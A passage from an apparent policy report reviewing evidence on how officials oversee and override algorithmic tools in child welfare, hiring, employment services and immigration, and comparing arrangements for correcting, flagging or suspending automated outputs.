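Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. They then trained models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while a "fair" model left out both.

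The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Neither model had much influence. Even when a model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

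Yet this weak influence changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

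Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. That fairly describes how often people followed the advice, but it is no reassurance to an agency, because reviewers who mostly ignored the discriminatory model still shifted their decisions in the direction it recommended.

The payments may have affected the result. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than by relying on their own judgement, so a banker who rejected the discriminatory model on principle could lose money. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described how they make decisions at work. They put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Officials have different duties, but they too may need an explicit instruction that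 avoiding discrimination matters more than agreeing with an accurate model.

### Scores that were wrong by accident

Experiments like these use invented or simplified decisions. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what officials did with wrong scores in real cases.

Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will later enter care or be reported again. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20. If the score for entering care is 18 or more for any child in the case, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag. A worker can still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

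For some time the tool miscalculated certain scores, mainly because its database searches wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The data covered 11,802 reports where workers could decide whether there should be an investigation, and left out allegations that the law requires to be investigated.

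Workers sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation when the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, compared with about 30 per cent when a score in that range was correct or too high. Their decisions proved reasonable, as more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers also overrode wrong flags more often than flags overall, although they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. They sent 66 per cent of all flagged cases for investigation, compared with 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

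*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later and more cautious re-analysis of the data by the same researchers, found that the fault had not affected cases at random. Families whose scores were too low may have differed from other families in ways a worker could see. The finding that workers used information other than the score still stands, but it is harder to say how much of the difference came from the error in the score.

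The 2020 study compared cases with mistaken flags to all flagged cases and found that workers overrode the mistaken flags more often. The 2022 study instead tested whether a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely than it would have been with no flag. It probably did, but the result was based on only 41 cases and did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Both findings can be true because workers may override mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigate some families because of them.

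The evidence is stronger for cases in which the tool understated the risk, where workers avoided many of the errors. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers also kept racial disparities smaller than the tool alone would have. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 62 per cent of cases involving Black children and 53 per cent of other cases. If the county had investigated the same number of cases but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent.

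The workers saw the score but gave more weight to a worrying call or a troubling file. They could correct a case this way without knowing that the score was wrong. They did not notice the software fault, which the county found later.

### Caseworkers who judged the case first

In Douglas County, Colorado, child-protection teams look at a machine-generated risk score only after they have discussed a case and reached a view. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The county had recently introduced the tool and let randomly chosen teams see the scores.

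A team read the family's history and the new report, then discussed whether to investigate. This took about 12 minutes per case on average. If the team had access to the tool, its members then opened the score, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the child would enter care within two years.

When the score agreed with the team, the caseworkers said so and moved on. The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision. Mid-range scores were of little use to people deciding whether to investigate or close a case. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

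When the score disagreed with the team, the caseworkers usually looked for reasons why the tool had gone wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to a family's past, or to particular factors such as alcohol, and that it ignored the present situation. These objections were often reasonable, because the tool did not use the new report, which might say that a child had just been injured or that a family was already getting help. But the caseworkers understood the tool poorly, and a reviewer who does can reject an output for a reason that sounds expert but is mistaken. Some had not read the training material, and teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score when the tool did not use criminal records.

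Across all the transcripts, a high score changed the team's decision only twice, once in a case of possible physical abuse with a score of 16 and once in a case of alleged sexual abuse with a score of 20. Both times the team had planned to take no further action, then decided that somebody should look into the case. A statistical test found no significant link between the scores and the decisions.

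These teams showed no sign of automation bias. It is much harder to tell whether they showed underreliance, because Eiermann and colleagues had no independent measure of which decisions were right. Even for children with the maximum score of 20, the predicted chance of entering care within two years was only about 35 per cent, so a team that closes a case with a score of 19 may well be right. The study covers one county early in the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, so staff elsewhere might behave differently.

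### Why the results differ

The reviewers in these studies had different jobs, knew different things and saw the software's output at different moments.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had besides the output | When they saw the output | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | Nonprofit caseworkers | Their own knowledge of the rules | With the question | Accepted wrong suggestions and ignored correct ones |
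| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public; civil servants | Evidence that contradicted the prediction | Before deciding | No greater deference to software than to experts |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Recruiters and bankers | The facts that the model had used | Before deciding | Followed both models weakly; bias remained |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | The call and the full records | Before deciding | Departed more often from wrong scores |
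| Eiermann and colleagues | Child-protection teams | The new report and the family's history | After a first decision | Seldom changed their minds |

Access to independent information probably best explains why some reviewers noticed wrong answers and others didn't. The hotline staff in Allegheny could hear about a child's injuries from the caller and look up the correct records even while the tool was reading zeros. The Los Angeles caseworkers had nothing to consult, so when they didn't know a rule they had to guess whether the chatbot's answer was right. The recruiters and bankers had the same facts about each applicant that the model used. They could weigh those facts differently but had no new ones with which to correct its output. This supports the Dutch data protection authority's view that a reviewer must be able to consider facts the software lacks.

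A reviewer can correct the facts by phoning the claimant, but needs the text of a rule to notice that it was misread. Gosciak and colleagues propose adding word-for-word quotations from policy documents to a chatbot's answers so that caseworkers can check the answers. They had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy, and they note that it works only if staff have the time and motivation to read the quotations.

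Tasks also differ in whether anyone can know the right answer. A question about a travel deduction has one correct answer under the rules, but a risk score is a forecast that nobody can confirm at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that earlier research found automation bias mostly in tasks such as flying aircraft and diagnosing illness, where a person can in principle establish the truth. Research on people's reluctance to follow algorithms mostly concerned predictions of human behaviour.

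That may partly explain why the Douglas County teams felt free to disregard a score. It also means that an agency can learn little from evidence on risk scores about how well its staff would check a chatbot's statements of law. The Los Angeles experiment is a better guide to that, even though its participants were not officials.

General experience seems to matter less than knowing how to do the task without the software. In Los Angeles, caseworkers with more years in the job did only slightly better. In Allegheny, many of the hotline staff had learned to read case files before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The same question could arise in an enquiry service. An agency that introduces a chatbot this year has staff who learned the rules by answering questions themselves. In ten years it may have few such staff, and a test it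 ran at the start would no longer describe its reviewers.

Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the automated output could matter too. The teams in Douglas County had already decided when they saw the score, and then defended their decision. In Los Angeles, caseworkers saw the suggestion together with the question, before they had formed a view. If they had answered first, they would probably have kept some of the correct answers they lost to wrong suggestions on easy questions. On hard questions, where unaided caseworkers were right only 22 per cent of the time, answering first could have made them stick to their own errors. Fogliato and colleagues report that experiments with asking reviewers to judge first have had mixed results.

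These explanations fit the studies but are unproven, because the studies differ in several ways at once. Nobody gave the Allegheny staff the same wrong scores without the case files, or showed the Douglas County teams the score before their discussion. The reviewers also had different time limits and faced different consequences for disagreeing with the software.

### Evidence on monitoring experts

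None of these studies tested monitoring experts. All the reviewers dealt with one question or one case at a time.

The nearest evidence comes from a randomised trial with supervisors in another American county, Northampton. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child-protection referrals over 14 months, with supervisors in the trial receiving a risk score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for those at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had grown.

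The results are encouraging about senior staff who use a score to choose where to act, unlike those from Douglas County, where scores seldom changed a decision. But the trial measured how much the score helped supervisors handle individual referrals. It does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong score, let alone whether an expert reading two hundred anonymous chatbot answers would find the bad ones.

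Before the Los Angeles experiment began, the SNAP specialists helped to label each question as easy, medium or hard. Gosciak and colleagues later compared these labels with the control group's results. Only 61 per cent of the questions labelled easy and 52 per cent of those labelled hard belonged in those groups, and most of those labelled medium belonged in a different group. Some of the mismatch may be chance, because few caseworkers answered each question. Still, an expert who decides which topics need a human check by how difficult they look could easily choose the wrong ones.

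Experts who compare many cases can notice patterns that frontline staff may miss. In Allegheny, hotline workers sent around 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation. An expert who asked why so many low-scoring families seemed to need investigating might have found the fault in the database.

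## Why reviewers with the power to override seldom use it

An official who notices that an output is wrong and has full authority to change it may still have sensible reasons to leave it alone. Changing it takes time, may require a written justification and draws attention to her, whereas accepting it often takes one click. Polish employment counsellors were critical of the algorithm they worked with and free to overrule it, yet they almost never did, so deference to software and a lack of formal power cannot explain every decision not to override.

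### Profiling in Polish employment offices

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". It calculated a score from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, such as the person's age and time out of work, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The profile limited what help someone could apply for. About a third of unemployed people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

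Counsellors could change an unemployed person's profile, but they were expected to type a justification into the system. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but only 0.58 per cent of profiles were changed. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014 and, at that rate, would have changed one or two of their profiles.

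About half the counsellors had overridden a profile, so ignorance of the option can't be the main reason they seldom did. The algorithm was also unreliable, so its quality doesn't explain why they accepted its profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions they made in advance instead of adjusting it to the results. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local offices said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

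*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) looks for the explanation in the counsellors' circumstances. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that researchers had focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automated systems, and had not systematically studied the conditions in which caseworkers supervise them. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish algorithm identifies four types of factors that shape this supervision: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, had also concluded that the reluctance to override depended on context. Other accounts of the same tool include examples that fit each type.

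The ministry gave counsellors mixed signals. It left them the final say, but it had introduced the tool to make their assessments more uniform, and each override reduced that uniformity. Its handbook allowed a counsellor to change a profile when she sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. Policy-makers also portrayed unemployed people as likely to give false answers to obtain services. A counsellor therefore had clear official support for an override if she suspected cheating, but much less if she thought the formula was unfair to an honest person.

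The main organisational problem was time. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor who interviews 60 people at seven minutes each, the pace in one understaffed office, spends seven hours on interviews alone. If she changes 12 profiles and needs three minutes to justify each change, that adds 36 minutes, or about the time of five interviews. She could reasonably decide to spend that time on the people still waiting.

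Targets also discouraged counsellors from overriding the profile. Offices with better results received extra money, which they could share among staff as bonuses, and results depended on the share of programme participants who later found work. If 60 of an office's 100 participants find work, its success rate is 60 per cent. If its counsellors then move ten harder-to-place people out of the third profile and into programmes, and two of them find jobs, the rate falls to 56 per cent, even though two more people are working.

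Managers could make this pressure explicit. One told employees to invest in people who were certain to attend a training course or internship, and called this "picking raisins". A counsellor who hears that has little reason to override someone's low profile.

Counsellors also had their own ideas about good professional work. Some believed that most people in the third profile had registered only to get free health insurance. One told the researchers that not having to look after this group was a big advantage because it gave her time for people she could help. This is a defensible way to divide her time when programmes have few places, but a counsellor who thinks like this is unlikely to look for people the algorithm has put in the third profile by mistake.

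Counsellors saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change of profile, and the ministry could inspect the record. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that local employment offices belong to local government, and that the ministry could not directly tell them how to distribute places on programmes. But the ministry could influence them through the software it developed for them.

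AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. This fear encouraged them to accept the algorithm's profile, because a wrong override was more likely to be discovered than a wrong acceptance. The system recorded changes to a profile, but the unemployed person had not seen which answers the counsellor ticked and could not appeal. One unemployed person told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he did not know which profile he had, or what the profiles were, so he could not easily have complained about an error.

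Interviews, documents and ministry statistics can show that these conditions mattered to staff, but not how much higher the override rate would have been without them. Offices used the same software in different ways, which suggests that local management made a difference. AlgorithmWatch describes areas where the computer in effect made the decision and others where counsellors treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

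Employment services may be especially prone to this problem. Putri and Syahrina's review of 21 empirical studies, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, found that automation reduced officials' discretion more in highly standardised fields such as employment services than in social welfare or policing. Only four of the studies concerned employment services, so the comparison is tentative. Jørring's *Automatically Prepared?* (2025), based on 25 interviews and more than 80 hours of observation in Danish employment services, describes digital tools that are supposed to help staff but create new difficulties on top of a high workload.

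### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The figure of 0.58 per cent understates how much Polish counsellors influenced the results. They could not easily change a profile without attracting attention, but they could choose which answers to enter.

The question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said she sometimes ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, and sometimes a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills, depending on what she thought the real difficulty was. Other questions drew conditional answers. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day if the pay were high enough, and the counsellor had seconds to decide whether this counted as readiness to commute.

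Counsellors could enter a different answer without written justification, and the change did not show up as an override. This is the easier route for a counsellor who wants a sensible result without an awkward conversation with her supervisor. Monitoring experts then see few overrides, as they do when an agent records a gift as a loan, so they have no reason to add the missing answer to the list.

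Such workarounds don't always help the person concerned. Another way of dealing with homelessness was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score, and so lost access to the regular programmes. If the counsellor had recorded this as an override, she would at least have had to write down why a homeless person should lose that access.

### Unequal effort at the Home Office

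Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case or action immigration caseworkers should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals for the tool through freedom of information requests.

EIN, an immigration law information service, cites the Guardian's report on these manuals. According to that report, Home Office officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes about their reasons, but those who accept one need not explain why. Asian Lite (2024) adds that to accept, an official clicks one button and confirms that the case has been updated on other Home Office systems. Privacy International has since published a redacted caseworker manual, which its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists among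 the annexes.

When journalists asked whether this arrangement created a bias towards acceptance, the Home Office declined to comment, but said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh it on its merits. The department has also said that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects", according to a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. If so, caseworkers are free of one pressure that could have influenced them, as the notice suggests, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting it.

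The extra work of overriding a recommendation probably matters little when the recommendation is plainly wrong. An official who sees that the software has confused two people will fill in the form. The work matters more when she has a doubt that would take ten minutes to put into words. If many cases are waiting, she may accept the recommendation and move on, even though doubtful cases are where the agency needs her judgement.

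According to Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention say officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons. Its August 2025 complaint to the regulator alleges that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. Privacy International opposes the tool, and these accounts do not include a rejection rate. They show that the screen makes acceptance easier, but not how many recommendations officials would otherwise have rejected.

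### When to ask for reasons

Requiring officials to explain an override in writing lets the person affected, or a court, see why the official treated her differently from others in the same position. It also discourages officials from overriding an output because of prejudice. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers overrode a fair model partly to suit their own preferences about nationality, and some might have hesitated if they had had to write that down.

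The reasons reviewers give for a change also help monitoring experts correct the source of the error. If thirty counsellors write that the list of obstacles has no entry for homelessness, someone can add one. The Polish ministry studied the reasons for changed profiles. Its report, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list among their sources, dates from 2014, the year the tool was introduced.

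These arguments apply to acceptances too, at least where the law treats the output as advice. The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations and describes an acceptance as a judgement that the immigration action is appropriate. If the official really makes that judgement, she should be able to give a reason for it. An agency that asks for reasons only when staff disagree with an output will learn almost nothing about why they accept the others.

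Requiring an explanation for every output, not only for rejections, would remove the imbalance but take much more time. If a caseworker handles 100 recommendations, rejects ten and needs two minutes for each explanation, explaining every decision takes 200 minutes instead of 20. For most of the extra explanations, the caseworker would probably just copy some version of "I agree" from one case to the next.

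A less time-consuming compromise would be to ask for reasons for all rejections and a random tenth of acceptances. In this example, the caseworker would spend 38 minutes writing 19 explanations. She would not know in advance which acceptances she would have to explain, so she could not count on avoiding the work by agreeing. The agency could also shorten the rejection form to a few common reasons and an optional comment. She might still write the sampled explanations by rote, and no arrangement of this kind will help much if she has only four minutes for each case.

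### Reviewers who doubt that their work matters

Monitoring experts have no claimant in front of them and may have more control over their time, but their motivation can suffer because they never learn what happened to the errors they reported. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of work over three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. The reviewers were eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant for their weekly exercises.

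Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant had behaved. The comments did not go straight into the system, because the lecturer first wanted to find out how good they were. Until week nine, the tutors were doing something close to flag-only review. That week, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to make it keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

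The reviewers found the workload manageable and felt free to work in their own way. They disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and the uncertainty about whether their comments had any effect. They were also unsure what they were meant to achieve. One felt that giving feedback was "like giving an opinion", and noticed that he might see a problem in one chat and the opposite in the next. An expert who checks a benefits assistant could have the same trouble if nobody has trained her to decide when an incomplete answer counts as wrong.

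Faas and colleagues then changed the tutors' screen so that they could filter conversations, save them for later, discuss them with one another, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and several enjoyed discussing conversations with other tutors. Messaging students gave some tutors a more direct way to correct the assistant's mistakes.

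The tutors' ratings of their own mastery of the task rose, with one exception, but in the final workshop all eight still asked whether their comments made a difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot solve this unless reviewers' reports change the system and reviewers can see that they do. A monitoring expert who has reported the same wrong paragraph about gifts three times, and finds it again in this week's sample, has good reason to put less effort into the fourth report.

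Agency reviewers who use the filter to pick the most interesting conversations will find their work less tedious, but they may rarely open the dull ones, where a wrong answer about a routine rule could go unnoticed.

The evidence comes from eight students on one course, and the researchers studied the tutors' experience rather than how many errors they caught. It supports telling reviewers what became of their reports, but does not prove that this would help them catch more errors. Public servants may also care more about the outcome than the tutors did, because a wrong benefit decision does more harm than an unhelpful hint in a statistics exercise.

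### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who works with an automated system and takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

Suppose a Polish counsellor interviews a homeless man for four minutes and accepts the algorithm's assignment of him to the third profile. The man gets no training, and a year later a journalist asks why. The ministry could correctly reply that the algorithm was only advisory and the counsellor had the final say. But the ministry had approved the questions and the formula, and short staffing had left the counsellor 15 seconds for each question.

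Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. An agency that can point to a reviewer may feel less need to fix a faulty system or to ask whether it should use an automated system at all.

The risk of blame can also make reviewers more active. If errors in accepted outputs often came to light and had consequences for staff, a sensible employee would check more outputs and might override too many. The Polish arrangement discouraged checks and overrides because every override left a record, while people had little chance to discover or challenge a wrong profile.

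The Polish counsellors feared questions from their own supervisors, but in public they do not seem to have become a moral crumple zone. Auditors, campaigners and the human rights commissioner directed their criticism at the system. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data it could use, and the government then abolished it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also traced important differences between the law and the algorithm to decisions by the ministry and the employment service.

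One objection to Elish's argument is that people still need an official who is responsible for their case. A claimant can explain to an official that a deposit was for a funeral and ask for a mistake to be corrected. If nobody at the front line is responsible, she may have to argue with a ministry about its formula when she only needs one entry corrected.

Some evidence suggests that people want human involvement in automated decisions, but only if the official has a real part in them. In *Balancing automation and discretion*, 43 participants used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, a human supervised it, or a human decided with its advice. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 14 people in each, the study could reliably detect only large differences. In interviews, participants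 said they valued human involvement but that it had to be meaningful rather than symbolic.

Under Elish's argument, an agency can still name its officials and hold them responsible for some of what the software does. The counsellor can fairly be held responsible for how she used the facts the homeless man told her, as long as she had time to hear them and could act on them without risking trouble. Her manager should answer for the four-minute interviews, and the ministry for a questionnaire that gave her no way to record that he had nowhere to live.

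## Choosing who may change, stop or withhold an answer

Even an agency that gives its reviewers enough time and protects them from unfair blame may decide not to let some of them change the software's output. Green describes governments as facing conflicting demands to apply the same rules to everyone and to respond to the particular person. Letting staff change outputs helps with individual cases but makes equal treatment harder.

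### The case for restricting changes

Suppose the benefit rules exempt one-off gifts of up to 500 euros, and two women claiming benefits in different towns each receive 520. One official ignores the extra 20 euros because the claimant is polite and clearly short of money, while the other counts the gift as income. Both officials may mean well, but the second woman has lost money because of where she lives. Software that applied the limit would have treated both women the same.

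Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces this idea to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. He notes that predictive models generally satisfy it in one sense, since the same input gives the same output until someone replaces the model. (Language models are less reliable in this respect.)

Restrictions also protect people from officials' prejudices. Zouridis and colleagues argue that automation has made large benefit and tax agencies more equitable in many respects, because individual officials' biases no longer affect who gets public benefits. A power to override can bring those biases back. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges and risk scores, warns that officials may follow recommendations selectively, in ways that disadvantage people who already face discrimination. Favouritism is harder to discover, because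 a claimant will not complain when a relative at the agency changes a refusal to a grant.

A small number of changes can also shift a policy. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, simulated this with housing data from 506 areas around Boston. In the simulation, a policy-maker wanted a model's yes-or-no predictions to depend little on an area's share of Black residents or its tax rate, and gave each aim a weight. A wide range of other weights would have led to the same decisions in all but 1 per cent of cases, so officials allowed to change only about five of the 506 decisions could end up carrying out a policy with quite different priorities.

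In a further test, simulated officials corrected some decisions to match the recorded facts. Accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under the central policy, but the measured imbalance by race was also higher, at 7.99 compared with 6.65. Although each correction was accurate, together they worked against the policy's aim. No real officials took part, and a model that is right 45 per cent of the time does worse than a coin toss. The simulation therefore shows that this problem is possible, but not how large it is likely to be.

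The need for precise wording is another reason to limit who may edit answers to the public. Lawyers may have spent a week on a paragraph about gifts, and an agent who shortens it during a call can easily drop a condition. If forty agents may edit it, the public could receive forty different explanations of the same law. Nobody can later establish what a claimant read if these edits replace the original text.

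Reviewers can make correct outputs wrong. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If reviewers correct 30 of those but spoil 40 of the 950 correct ones, 60 outputs end up wrong instead of 50. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, recommends that agencies effectively bar staff from interfering with a machine's outputs on tasks it does clearly better than people.

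### The case for letting officials change outputs

Consistent treatment helps only if the software can identify which cases are alike. South Africa's check of bank accounts cannot distinguish wages from money relatives send for a funeral, so it always counts both as income.

Binns counters the maxim about like cases with another of Aristotle's remarks, that nobody can rightly pronounce on human behaviour in general terms. Lawyers call the resulting ideal individual justice, or in German *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. It requires an official to assess a person on her own circumstances, without relying on generalisations from similar people. Binns points out that even a very detailed model generalises, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. More data may reduce mistakes, but the model still wouldn't be assessing each person individually.

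Binns argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Child-welfare staff said something similar in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021). Every participant stressed that each case has its own context and that a family's circumstances often change while the case is open. They had an interest in defending their own discretion, but a score can be out of date within a few months.

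Zouridis and colleagues say that automation has made treatment fairer overall but has also made it harder to empathise with hard cases. Their example is Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter recovering from a heart attack is found fit for work against his doctor's advice.

The research on statistical prediction also leaves room for people to change outputs. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, accepts the evidence that statistical methods outperform human judgement when both use the same data, but argues that the responsible official must determine whether the software's data include everything that matters. For example, an official who knows what the funeral money was for has relevant information that the software lacks.

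A ban on changes can also force staff to let errors through. An agent might have to send a letter that she can see refuses a benefit because of a misplaced comma, and it would be hard to explain why to anyone outside the agency. She may then take the blame for an output she had no power to change.

Applying a rule consistently doesn't help if the rule is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated benefit debts by averaging people's income over time. A student who earned 13,000 dollars in half a year of work and claimed benefits in the other half would appear to have earned 500 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The method made the same error for everyone in her position. Zerilli and colleagues cite Robodebt, which the courts found illegal, as the clearest international example of how not to automate public functions.

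Uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably also breaches British legal rules against fettering and improper delegation, according to Zerilli and colleagues. Under the delegation rule, if parliament gives a power to a minister, only the minister or the department's staff may use it, unless the statute lets them pass it on. They argue that where an outside company built the software, an official who relies on it uncritically may have delegated the decision to its developers. They expect more litigation, but such questions had not yet been a major concern in the six countries they examined.

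McCann (2023) argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that an algorithm has no discretion of its own. The danger, in his view, is that automation changes the relations between the people involved and reduces the discretion the legislature granted.

### Dividing the task

These arguments are strongest for different parts of an output, so they conflict less than they seem to. The arguments for restriction best fit arithmetic, fixed limits and approved wording, while those against it are strongest where an official knows a fact that the software lacks or where the law leaves a choice open.

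Zerilli and colleagues would similarly leave calculation to the machine and judgement to people. In a benefit case, the software could add up the claimant's income while the official decides whether a particular deposit counts as income. If it does not, she should correct that entry and rerun the calculation instead of typing over the total, so that anything that depends on the total also changes. The system should record her correction as an override. Otherwise the correction will become a hidden workaround like those the Polish counsellors used.

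Binns also warns that agencies may apply human judgement unevenly and so create new inequities. An official may look at the circumstances of a confident claimant who phones and argues, while someone who accepts the letter gets only the software's result. An agency that permits exceptions should therefore mention them in every refusal, and ask everyone the questions that would show whether one applies.

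### Seven arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Person concerned | Consistency | Cost | Later outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free editing | Gets a correction at once, if the official is right | Weak; results vary with the official | Low per case | Unchanged, unless experts study the edits |
| Editing with reasons | Gets a quick correction and an explanation | Better; others can compare the reasons | A few minutes per change | Unchanged, but the reasons point to faults |
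| Rejection and handling by a person | Waits while an official starts afresh | Depends on training and guidance | High per case | Unchanged |
| A supervisor's approval | Waits for two people to agree | Better, if supervisors share a standard | Two people's time | Unchanged, but supervisors may notice patterns |
| Flag-only review | Keeps the wrong output for now | Uniform, errors included | Very low at the front line | Improve only if experts act on the flags |
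| Source correction by experts | Gets no help with an earlier output | Uniform from then on | High at first, low per person | Corrected, or wrong in a new way |
| Suspension of the system | Waits for staff to do the work | Known errors stop; manual results may vary | Very high in a busy service | None until someone restarts it |

An agency can combine these arrangements. For example, an agent might edit an answer and give reasons, and a manager might suspend the topic while an expert corrects the source. Flag-only review looks cheapest partly because claimants bear the cost of errors that nobody corrects.

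A supervisor's approval does not guarantee a better decision, since automation bias affects experts as much as novices, according to Zerilli and colleagues. Approval helps most when the supervisor can see something the official cannot, such as how colleagues decided similar cases. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest a lighter control, in which agencies set clear limits on what officials may change and examine the reasons of anyone who often departs from the recommendations. Those reasons matter more than the number of changes, because an official who handles all the homeless applicants may have good grounds to override the recommendations far more often than her colleagues.

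It also matters whether a change helps or harms the claimant. Changing a proposed grant to a refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while the opposite change may cost the agency some money. It makes sense to let one official make a change in the claimant's favour, but to require a hearing and a second official for a change against her. Experts should check a sample of the favourable changes too, because people who benefit from favouritism will not report it.

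An agency needs a plan for the work that returns to staff when it suspends an automated system. If a chatbot answers 700 messages a day and each would take an agent five minutes, switching it off creates about 58 hours of work a day, or roughly eight full-time jobs. Suspending one topic that accounts for 20 of those messages creates less than two hours of work a day. Managers who can only switch off the whole system will probably hesitate too long, so the agency should be able to suspend one topic, or to stop automated refusals while automated approvals continue. It should also name who may order a suspension and who may end it.

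### Correcting an answer and correcting its source

The agent's correction changes the answer for the woman with the washing machine and no one else. The expert's new paragraph on gifts corrects the source, so it helps only people who ask later.

If the source is correct but the software lacked a fact about the claimant, an official needs to correct only her case. An expert needs to correct only the source if a tester finds a wrong paragraph before anyone has read it. Once people have received an answer from a faulty source, the agency has to correct both the source and the cases it knows about, and look for the others who received the answer.

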